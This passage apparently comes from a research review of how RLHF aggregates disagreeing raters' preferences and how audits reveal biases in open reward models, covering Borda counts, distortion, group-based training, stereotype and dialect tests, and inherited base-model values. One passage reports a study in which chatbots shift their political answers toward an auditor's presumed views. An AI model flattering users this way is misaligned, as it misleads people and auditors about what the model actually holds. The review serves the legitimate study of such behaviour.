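B now ranks first, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. A fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.31 above A, so it wrongly predicts that 58% of raters prefer B. With a β of 0.1, RLHF would produce a chatbot that gives B about 95% of the time. Nash learning would always choose A, because most raters prefer A to each alternative.

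Adding C changed the winner even though every rater prefers B to C. This change was an improvement, because the minority's ranking of C above A suggests they strongly dislike A. But that evidence depends on which other answers the developer included. If pairs are drawn at random, A scores highest when C makes up less than a fifth of the candidate answers, and B scores highest when C makes up more.

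Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They estimated how much people of different political leanings favoured each response, then calculated Borda counts for hypothetical comparisons between the responses. Changing how often each response appeared could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top response for 136 (9%). These results show that the problem can arise outside contrived examples, but they don't measure how often it occurs in preference data, because they come from survey responses and not chatbot answers.

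The same researchers argue that the Borda count promotes mediocrity. In their example, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large type strongly prefers short ones, and a third type slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the higher average benefit, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, even though they win only 50.3% of comparisons. With a β of 0.1, training on those choices would make the medium summary about 1.1 times as likely as either alternative, while training on the average benefit would make each alternative 28 times as likely as the medium summary.

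### When the Borda count goes wrong

Ignoring differences between raters is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average benefit rank answers the same way if individual raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on that distribution. Errors from ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions.

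The assumption fails when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. One example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else, so the reward model learns to give information about the grant a lower score, although poorer students may need it to afford college.

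The Borda count handles such cases badly because it replaces each person's benefit with a percentile. An answer that is better for someone than 90% of the alternatives scores 90%, whether it is slightly useful or changes their life. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this also has an advantage, because a rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

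Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. In the three-answer example, A's supporters could falsely claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did so, B's count would fall below 60% and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but organised users of a public voting site might.

### What choices reveal about types of rater

A better formula cannot fully solve the problem because, as in the earlier 50-50 example, anonymous choices between two answers can look the same whether raters form opposed groups or are guessing. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that this can happen with every pair of answers at once, if half of raters value exactly the features the other half dislike.

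Asking each rater to choose the best of three answers can distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are guessing. For example, half of raters might prefer longer answers and half shorter ones, with each step in length changing a rater's score for an answer by 3 points. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, raters would split evenly on every pair. But when all three appear together, the short and long answers would each win about 48% of the time and the medium one only about 5%. If everyone guessed, each would win a third of the time.

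Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given unlimited raters and sufficiently varied answers. This requires each person's score to be a weighted sum of known features and their mistakes to follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. Real preferences will satisfy neither condition exactly. The recovered distribution shows how common each type of rater is, but not which type a particular rater belongs to.

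Saravanan and colleagues instead use repeated questions and a "no preference" button to decide how to treat each pair of answers. Their rule is to ask for more information if hidden ties (α) are common, personalise if lasting disagreement (τ) is high, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. In simulations, a rule based only on anonymous choices did little better than picking one of these three actions at random, while adding data from the repeated questions and the button usually led to the right one. Developers would still have to decide how much disagreement justifies personalising.

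### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the trained chatbot

A distortion of 1 means that training lost nothing. In the opening example, a chatbot that always gives A provides 0.6 units instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

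The researchers assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. A number s sets how reliably they choose. At s = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

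which is about 2.5 at s = 5.

The proof uses a population like the following. 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group nearly always picks the special answer, while the large group picks against it only 62% of the time, so the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Pairs of other answers also split evenly. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the choices don't distinguish them.

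Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The guarantee for RLHF is worse. If there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the original model, RLHF's distortion at s = 5 could exceed 2.5 but not 6.4.

The distortion is much worse when the chatbot must stay close to the original model, as it normally must. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the original chatbot almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the two answers the chatbot does write, and ranks those two in the wrong order. In this case, the distortion grows exponentially with s.

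This requires the candidate answers to differ greatly from what the chatbot normally writes. Developers may avoid the problem if they take candidates from the chatbot itself, and are more exposed to it if they reuse an old dataset written by other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the candidates match the chatbot's normal answers. All these figures are worst cases, not estimates of what happens in practice.

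### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to test how the choice of raters and the treatment of their disagreements affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings.

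All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. One was "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?" An uncensored model wrote the replies, sometimes instructed to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The results may not carry over to everyday requests.

Men rated the replies as less toxic and less biased than women did. Conservatives rated them as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both qualities than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the replies less helpful than the youngest group did. German and American participants' toxicity ratings did not clearly differ.

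The headline percentages make the differences sound larger than they are. Ali and colleagues say that men rated replies "18% less toxic", but the extended version (2025) shows that this is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Black participants' ratings of emotional awareness were reported as 44% higher. If this is also a difference in odds, it would raise agreement from 50% to 59%.

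The researchers then used DPO to train seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, as did training on White rather than Black participants' ratings. Training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

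So the choice of raters affected the models, but another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might seem more emotionally aware to Black users but less so to GPT-4o-mini. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on 50 replies, but this doesn't show whether members of each group would too. Agreement on toxicity was also low within groups, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

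### Majority votes and complete ratings

Ali and colleagues' best-known result compares ways of handling disagreement between people who rate the same reply. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies. The table shows how much each way of handling their ratings lowered toxicity compared with no training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
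| Average the ratings for each reply | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, though it also erases disagreement by leaving one number per reply. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it weakens training. A simpler explanation, which also fits the averaging result, is that both methods use everyone's ratings, whereas majority voting often doesn't. Three people rating on a five-point scale often have no majority, and when only two agree, the vote ignores the third person's rating.

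The amount of data also differs, with 5,475 toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority ratings, and only about 15% of replies had unanimous ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence against throwing ratings away, but weak evidence that a model trained on every rating represents minorities better, because the researchers measured toxicity, not how well the model suited people who had been outvoted.

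Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. It fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings, as one would expect if strength of opinion is useful in training. The training method made an even larger difference. In a separate test that trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020.

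### Predicting a range of scores

One alternative keeps a single reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each answer an average score and a spread. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the Bradley-Terry one. A wide spread marks an answer whose score seems to depend on something the model cannot see. A developer can inspect such answers, or penalise them by using a score near the bottom of the range.

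One test of this used HH, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The reward models then scored pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25% of pairs. A second model, which predicted a full distribution of scores, did so in 32% of pairs when the test used the distribution's average, but in 13% when it used the bottom 1%. This second model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

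This method needs no information about raters, which makes it easy to use with existing datasets. Without that information, however, it cannot reliably distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are inconsistent. It also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it does not capture the fact that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. The test involved two sets of instructions, and the difference between them may be easier to detect than differences between cultures.

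### Separate models for groups

A developer who knows each rater's group can train a reward model for each one. If the groups are unknown, a program can look for them in the choices. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with a version of DPO that trains several chatbots at once:

1. The developer chooses a number of types and starts with one copy of the chatbot for each.
2. The program calculates how probable each rater's choices are under each copy, and from this the probability that the rater belongs to each type.
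3. It retrains every copy on all the choices, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to that type.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the types settle.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. The first type's copy of the model gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 0.8, and the second type's copy gives each 0.4. The rater has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type after one choice and an 89% chance after three. The method therefore needs several choices from each rater, linked by an identifier. Shirali and colleagues point out that the method is complex and is not guaranteed to find the right types.

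*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the resulting set of models to a committee, which still needs a rule for deciding which member answers. If the chatbot has no information about its user, the developer has to combine the groups again. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging the groups' scores, using the averages to relabel the preference data, and training one chatbot on the relabelled data. This uses the data well, but the developer must train and store a reward model for every group.

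They also found a way to learn the average without separate reward models. One rater of each type judges every pair, and a single reward model is trained only on the unanimous verdicts. Suppose there are two equally common types, both choosing according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and one prefers A by 1 unit while the other prefers B by 5. The two raters will usually disagree, but when they agree, they choose B 98% of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 4, the difference between the two preferences. Dividing it by the number of types gives B's average advantage, 2 units.

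In a test with three artificial types of rater who preferred different lengths, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But it discards every disagreement and works only if raters' mistakes follow the formula. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training method of this kind that reliably finds the average must also discard disagreements.

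### Protecting the worst-off group

Averaging preferences can still serve a small group poorly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the minimum loss to a group from using a single reward model grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. They propose learning a reward model for each group, then training one chatbot to maximize the lowest expected score among the groups.

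To illustrate the problem, they used film reviews to create a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that preferred concise text. A chatbot trained with one reward model wrote very positive text but did not try to be concise. They tested their own method on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, and reported that it outperformed existing methods.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead protect groups by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much worse off it is than it would be with a chatbot trained only for it. The table applies these rules to the opening example, assuming that the developer knows everyone's benefits and trains without a penalty.

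| What the developer maximises or minimises | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score | 100% |
| Highest average benefit | 0% |
| Highest benefit for the worst-off group | 83% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 17% |

The last two rules give nearly opposite results. The first group gains only 1 unit even from its favourite answer, so raising the lowest benefit means giving that answer most of the time. The second group can lose 5 units, so limiting regret favours B. Neither rule depends on how many people are in each group.

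The maximin rule also depends on the level of each group's scores, but comparisons reveal only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but that group would then never be the worst off, and the chatbot would always give A. Shirali and colleagues prove that among rules that combine the groups' scores for one answer at a time, only weighted sums avoid this problem. Regret also avoids it, because the added constant cancels out.

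None of these rules avoids the problem of comparing how much different groups have at stake. A Bradley-Terry model estimates how much people care from how consistently they choose, so a group of careful raters appears to have more at stake than a careless group, even if both would benefit equally.

### One model per person

Training a separate reward model for each person avoids combining people, but it requires far more data from each of them. If a rater prefers long answers and chooses them 73% of the time when two answers differ only in length, the rater's majority choice will match this one preference 88% of the time with five comparisons and 97% of the time with 15.

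Developers can reduce the data an individual reward model needs by training most of the model on everyone's choices and adjusting only a small part for each person. People with unusual tastes then get predictions closer to the average than their actual tastes until they have made many choices, as small groups do under partial pooling. Individual models also require developers to store each user's history, have no data on new users, and learn a user's liking for flattery or padding along with their values.

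## Whose opinions finished reward models favour

Because a reward model can score any text, anyone with a copy can test whose opinions it favours, even without its training data. But Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major AI lab had openly released a reward model. The tests below therefore cover open models, mostly from universities, smaller companies and individual developers, and their results may not apply to the reward models behind the best-known chatbots.

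### Scoring the answers to a survey question

The usual audit borrows a survey that people from many groups have already answered. Suppose the survey asks whether the government should spend more, about the same or less on public parks. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Give the reward model the question with each answer in turn and record the scores. Say that "more" scores 2, "about the same" 1 and "less" 0.
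2. Turn the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, a calculation called softmax. This gives 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. With only two answers, it is the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Measure the distance from a group's answers. In group 1, 50% said "more", 30% "about the same" and 20% "less". Because the answers have an order, the auditor uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one set of percentages into the other. Here, 16.5 points move from "more" to "about the same" and 11 points from there to "less", for a total of 27.5.
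4. Divide by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. The largest distance is 200, for moving all 100 points two places, so the match is 0.86.

Group 2, in which 20% said "more", 30% "about the same" and 50% "less", gets a match of only 0.56. Each group's overall match with the reward model is its average match over hundreds of questions.

### Seven reward models and 60 groups

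In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied this method to seven open reward models from 2023: UltraRM, Starling, Beaver, LLM-Blender and three from the OpenAssistant project. The survey data came from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls by the Pew Research Center. Elle used 493 questions and 60 groups defined by 12 characteristics, such as age, income, religion and political party.

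How closely a reward model matched a group's opinions depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups was similar for all seven models. The rank correlation between two models' orderings averaged 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The best-matched groups included people with family incomes below $30,000, people who supported neither main party, Southerners and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

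The models agreed most about income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much less about education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Sex and citizenship each had only two groups, so any two models either agreed or disagreed completely. The figure for sex (0.43) means that six of the seven models favoured one group and one favoured the other, while the figure for citizenship (0.05) means a split of five to two. If each model favoured one of the two groups at random, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time.

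When Elle repeated the audit with groups from PRISM, the orderings were less consistent, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 for the different characteristics.

### A model with no opinions

Seven models could rank groups alike because they share some opinions or because they have almost none. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey. Many models tended to pick whichever answer was labelled "A". After the researchers corrected for this by shuffling the answers, every model's responses were closer on average to an even spread than to the real census figures. As a result, every model appeared to best match the groups whose own answers were evenly divided.

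The parks question shows how this happens. The example now includes a third group, in which 90% said "more", 8% "about the same" and 2% "less". The table gives each group's match with three reward models. The second model's scores are the first model's divided by ten, and the third model gives every answer the same score.

| Group's answers (more, same, less) | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Equal scores |
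|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Group 2: 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Group 3: 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The first two models rank the answers in the same order as group 3. But group 3 drops from a close second to a distant last when the scores shrink, because its members are nearly unanimous.

Some of Elle's findings fit this explanation. In the Pew surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that low-income people had the most evenly spread answers of any income group, and moderates the most evenly spread of any ideological group. Elle's reward models matched low-income people well and people with more extreme views poorly. Reward models score the text of each answer instead of choosing a letter, so they may not have the same tendency to pick "A". But any model whose scores are close together will match evenly divided groups best.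 Elle doesn't report how the 60 groups would rank for a model that scored every answer equally. If that ranking were much the same, the correlation of 0.67 would be weak evidence about the models' opinions.

Differences in scale could also explain why the size of the match varied so much between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for sentences about workers that differed only in the gender of the pronoun. The average gap for an occupation was 27 points in one reward model and 0.002 in another. Softmax would turn the first gap into a near-certain preference and the second into an almost even split. An auditor could reduce this problem by first rescaling each model's scores until its predicted percentages fit real raters' choices.

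### Stereotypes and prompting

Elle also tested the models on two stereotype benchmarks, BBQ and StereoSet. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups running from a crime scene and asks who was responsible. Unless the text gives the answer, the right response is that nobody can tell. StereoSet gives a short text and three ways to continue it, of which one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant.

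On BBQ, Beaver never gave "unknown" its highest score, while one of the OpenAssistant models tended to favour it. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, yet on StereoSet it favoured stereotypes about every kind of group. Beaver and two OpenAssistant models scored all three kinds of StereoSet sentence about equally, even the irrelevant ones. Their similar scores probably reflect poor understanding more than fairness.

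Elle then tried to change the models' leanings with three kinds of prompt. One described a person from the target group, one told the model to answer as a member of that group, and one added a survey question about group membership with the answer filled in. The effects on OpinionQA were statistically significant but small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15), and the models usually matched a group better without the prompt. On StereoSet, the prompts made two models favour stereotypes more often and one less often. A developer therefore can't count on correcting a reward model by telling it whose views to adopt.

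Finished chatbots seem to respond more to such cues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six recent chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave answers closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions. Their answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. A survey audit may therefore partly measure how a chatbot adjusts its answers to the auditor's presumed views.

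### From survey options to ordinary answers

Elle did not test whether a reward model's scores for survey options predict its scores for ordinary chatbot answers. A chatbot asked about public spending would normally write several sentences, perhaps with arguments on both sides. A reward model might score that reply above every survey option, or score it mainly on length and tone. The Community Alignment study described earlier gives some reason to doubt that the survey scores are predictive, because people from countries that differ in values surveys made similar choices among everyday chatbot answers.

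Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on full sentences, which are a step closer to ordinary answers. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, in a similar style and length. Three open reward models, including UltraRM, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was strong on climate change and energy but reversed on taxation. GPT-3.5 may have written one side more persuasively, which could have affected the scores. These results don't contradict Elle's, since a model with weak preferences can score left-leaning statements higher and still match moderates best. But read separately, the two studies give quite different impressions of UltraRM's politics.

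Small changes in format can also affect scores. Elle tried many formats for one survey question and found no significant effect on the ranking of its answers, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found much more sensitivity to format with StereoSet. One model, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical but coherent one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, that share fell to about 13%.

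### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The seven models Elle scored in 2024 were already fairly old. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, mostly newer, and found a more specific pattern of stereotyping. Of the 16 that were dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet, 12 favoured occupational stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the opposite.

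An average over all categories can hide differences between them. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, gave the higher score to the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of pairs overall, which looks neutral. The figure was 36% for gender and 42% for occupation, but 57% for race and 60% for religion (based on only 78 pairs).

Even two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in the sentences about workers, but it favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet more than the other four models that the researchers studied closely. This can happen because the first test measures whether a model favours one gender overall, and the second measures whether it favours conventional descriptions of each gender.

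Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that many newer reward models still favour some stereotypes. They did not compare the models' opinions with those of demographic groups, so their results don't show whether Elle's ranking of the 60 groups still holds.

### A political lean without political choices

Reward models can favour left-leaning statements even when their training data has nothing to do with politics, which suggests that raters are not the only source of their political leanings. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four collections of facts from which they had removed the few political examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the model gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones.

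No rater had expressed a political preference in this training, so the lean must have come from somewhere else. Fulay and colleagues tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared certain phrases. A simple program that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean for only one of the four collections. The lean may well come from the base model or the wording of the test statements, but the researchers did not identify the cause.

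### Love and freedom

A comparison of one-word answers gives more direct evidence about the influence of base models. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary, up to 256,000 of them, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

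The search also found low scores that developers probably did not intend. One Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, close to "killers" and "massacres". The researchers suggest that training against harmful answers may be responsible. If the names of some groups appear mostly in hateful answers that raters rejected, a reward model can learn to score the names themselves lower, much as irrelevant answers about sustainability could teach it to score environmental advice lower.

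Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the difference between Gemma and Llama more systematically. They used a psychological dictionary that groups words about individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability, under "agency", and words about relationships, such as love, family and friendship, under "communion". They used ten reward models to score these words as answers to 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing and 27 versions of the question about the worst thing.

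The six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the four Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

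The researchers found the same difference in the base models. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers to these questions, and Gemma to communion words. This was true both of the versions that Meta and Google had tuned to follow instructions and of the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the difference existed before any preference training.

A second test runs the mathematics of RLHF backwards. As explained earlier, RLHF multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(score/β). Someone who knows the probabilities before and after training can therefore work out the scores:

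score = β × ln(probability after / probability before) + a constant

Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it, then calculated the scores that would turn Gemma into Llama. Because very rare words can produce huge ratios by accident, they weighted each word by its average probability in the two models. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" received the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

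### How far preference training removes the difference

Published reward models often differ in both training data and base model. To separate the effects of the two, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another.

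With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. The Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" had risen, as had the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", but a gap remained. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it.

The gap may be harder to remove in other cases. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained after training on about 100,000 comparisons. Other researchers had trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these also had a large gap between them. Their fitting method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it might also preserve its leanings. But their data were different too, so the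 comparison can't show that the method was responsible.

A base model's leanings probably persist in the reward model because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences in score between answers that raters compared. If few comparisons are between answers that favour independence and answers that favour family ties, the reward model has to extrapolate using the associations it learned from ordinary text.

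Three features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The researchers judged progress by one-word answers to one question, although their earlier work found similar patterns in slightly longer answers. They also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which takes less compute but may leave more of the base model's leanings in place. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of what the reward models inherited may have come from Meta's and Google's preference training.

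### African American Language

Dialect can also affect a reward model's scores. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons with a known preferred answer. A program translated the prompts and answers from mainstream American English into African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers also used 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions.

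| Test | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| Picking the preferred answer after translation | Accuracy 4 percentage points lower on average, at worst 7; significant in 12 models |
| Same text in both varieties, translated by program | All 17 scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations |
| Same text in both varieties, written by people | 6 scored the mainstream version higher, 9 the African American Language version, 2 showed no clear difference |
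| Replies to a prompt in African American Language | All 17 scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations |

Some of the additional errors involved safety. One model gave the higher score to a refusal when the PIN question was in its mainstream version, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was translated.

The contrast between the second and third rows is a reason for caution. In an earlier test of the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak African American Language rated the translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have given the translated texts lower scores because they were awkward. A useful control would be to make the same number of unnatural changes unrelated to the dialect. The human-written texts avoid this problem, but they had no prompts and look little like chatbot answers. Together, the tests are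 good evidence that many reward models handle the translated text less well, but much weaker evidence that they penalise the dialect as people write it.

A reward model that favours mainstream replies may also give some users what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. That finding doesn't justify lower accuracy when these users write to a chatbot in African American Language.

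Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy. Their tests can't confirm this, because the base models' training data may also have contained too little of it.

### Finding the source of a leaning

A reward model's leaning can come from the raters, the candidate answers, the base model or the fitting method, including the training formula and any data cleaning. To find the effect of one, a developer has to change it and keep the other three the same. The third column gives the closest test among the studies described so far.

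| Suspected source | What the developer changes | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Who judges the same answers | Ali and colleagues trained models on liberals' or conservatives' ratings |
| Candidate answers | The answers shown to the same raters | Zhang and colleagues kept an artificial rater's preference fixed and varied the answers |
| Base model | The model that training starts from | Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma on the same data |
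| Fitting method | The formula or cleaning applied to the same choices | The models trained on 630,000 comparisons, though their data also differed |

The first two tests measured chatbots that researchers had trained directly on the choices, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

The sources can also interact, as when a base model's leaning shrinks with more preference data. A developer can check for this by changing two things at once. Suppose a developer trains four reward models from two base models and two groups of raters, then measures how often each scores an answer about independence above one about family:

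| | Raters from group 1 | Raters from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 70% | 60% |
| Base model 2 | 55% | 45% |

Switching the raters changes the result by 10 points with either base model, and switching the base model changes it by 15 points with either group. If the last figure were 55% instead of 45%, the choice of raters would matter only with the first base model, and no single number would describe its effect. Each combination also needs several training runs with different random starting points. If otherwise identical runs vary between 65% and 75%, a 10-point difference between two single runs could easily be chance.

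Few outsiders can afford such experiments, and comparisons between published models are a weak substitute. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with better scores on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial and religious stereotypes. This link disappeared among models built on the same family of base models, so the family predicted stereotype avoidance better than the benchmark score did. They also found that some reward models favour male pronouns and others female ones. They concluded that this largely depends on the individual training run, but the models also differed in their data, base models and fitting methods, which could also explain the result.

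To isolate which feature of an answer changes its score, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, add "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. Any difference in score must come from the added words, although real answers seldom begin that way. Running the same test on reward models trained from different base models, or on different raters' choices, would help locate the source of the difference.

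A developer who has the preference data can start with an easier check, comparing the reward model's predictions with raters' choices on pairs left out of training. If raters chose the answer about independence in 50% of those pairs and the model predicts 60%, the raters' choices don't explain the extra 10 points, so recruiting a more balanced group of raters would be the wrong remedy. The check works only for the kinds of answers that raters compared, and a base model's leanings are likely to matter most for kinds that raters never saw.

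## Which judgements to correct and which to respect

A developer who knows where a reward model's leaning comes from still has to decide whether to remove it. One rater may have picked the longer answer, another the religious one and a third the one that avoided a dialect. To call any of these choices biased, the developer has to compare it with something other than the choice itself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) connects this problem to the philosophical distinction between facts and values. Studying what people choose can't establish what a chatbot ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Developers who copy people's choices still have to decide whose choices to copy.

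### Four standards for calling a choice mistaken

The least controversial standard for correcting a judgement is verifiable fact. A rater who prefers the answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president has made a mistake. But many requests are for advice, comfort or a wedding toast, where there may be no fact to check.

Another standard is what the rater would choose on reflection. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference:

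- Actual preferences: the ones a person has when choosing.
- Informed preferences: the ones a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement.
- Ideal preferences: the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

Ideal preferences are the hardest to defend as a guide to someone's good. A being with unlimited mental abilities might be so unlike the rater that its wishes reveal little about what is good for the rater. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that defining a person's good by fully informed preferences is unworkable.

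Fumagalli defends the more modest standard of informed preferences. Critics object that there is no reason to believe in an "inner rational agent" whose consistent wishes lie beneath a person's inconsistent choices. Fumagalli replies that we can identify informed preferences without assuming such an agent, by stating the conditions a preference must meet, such as being based on accurate information about the options, and checking which preferences meet them.

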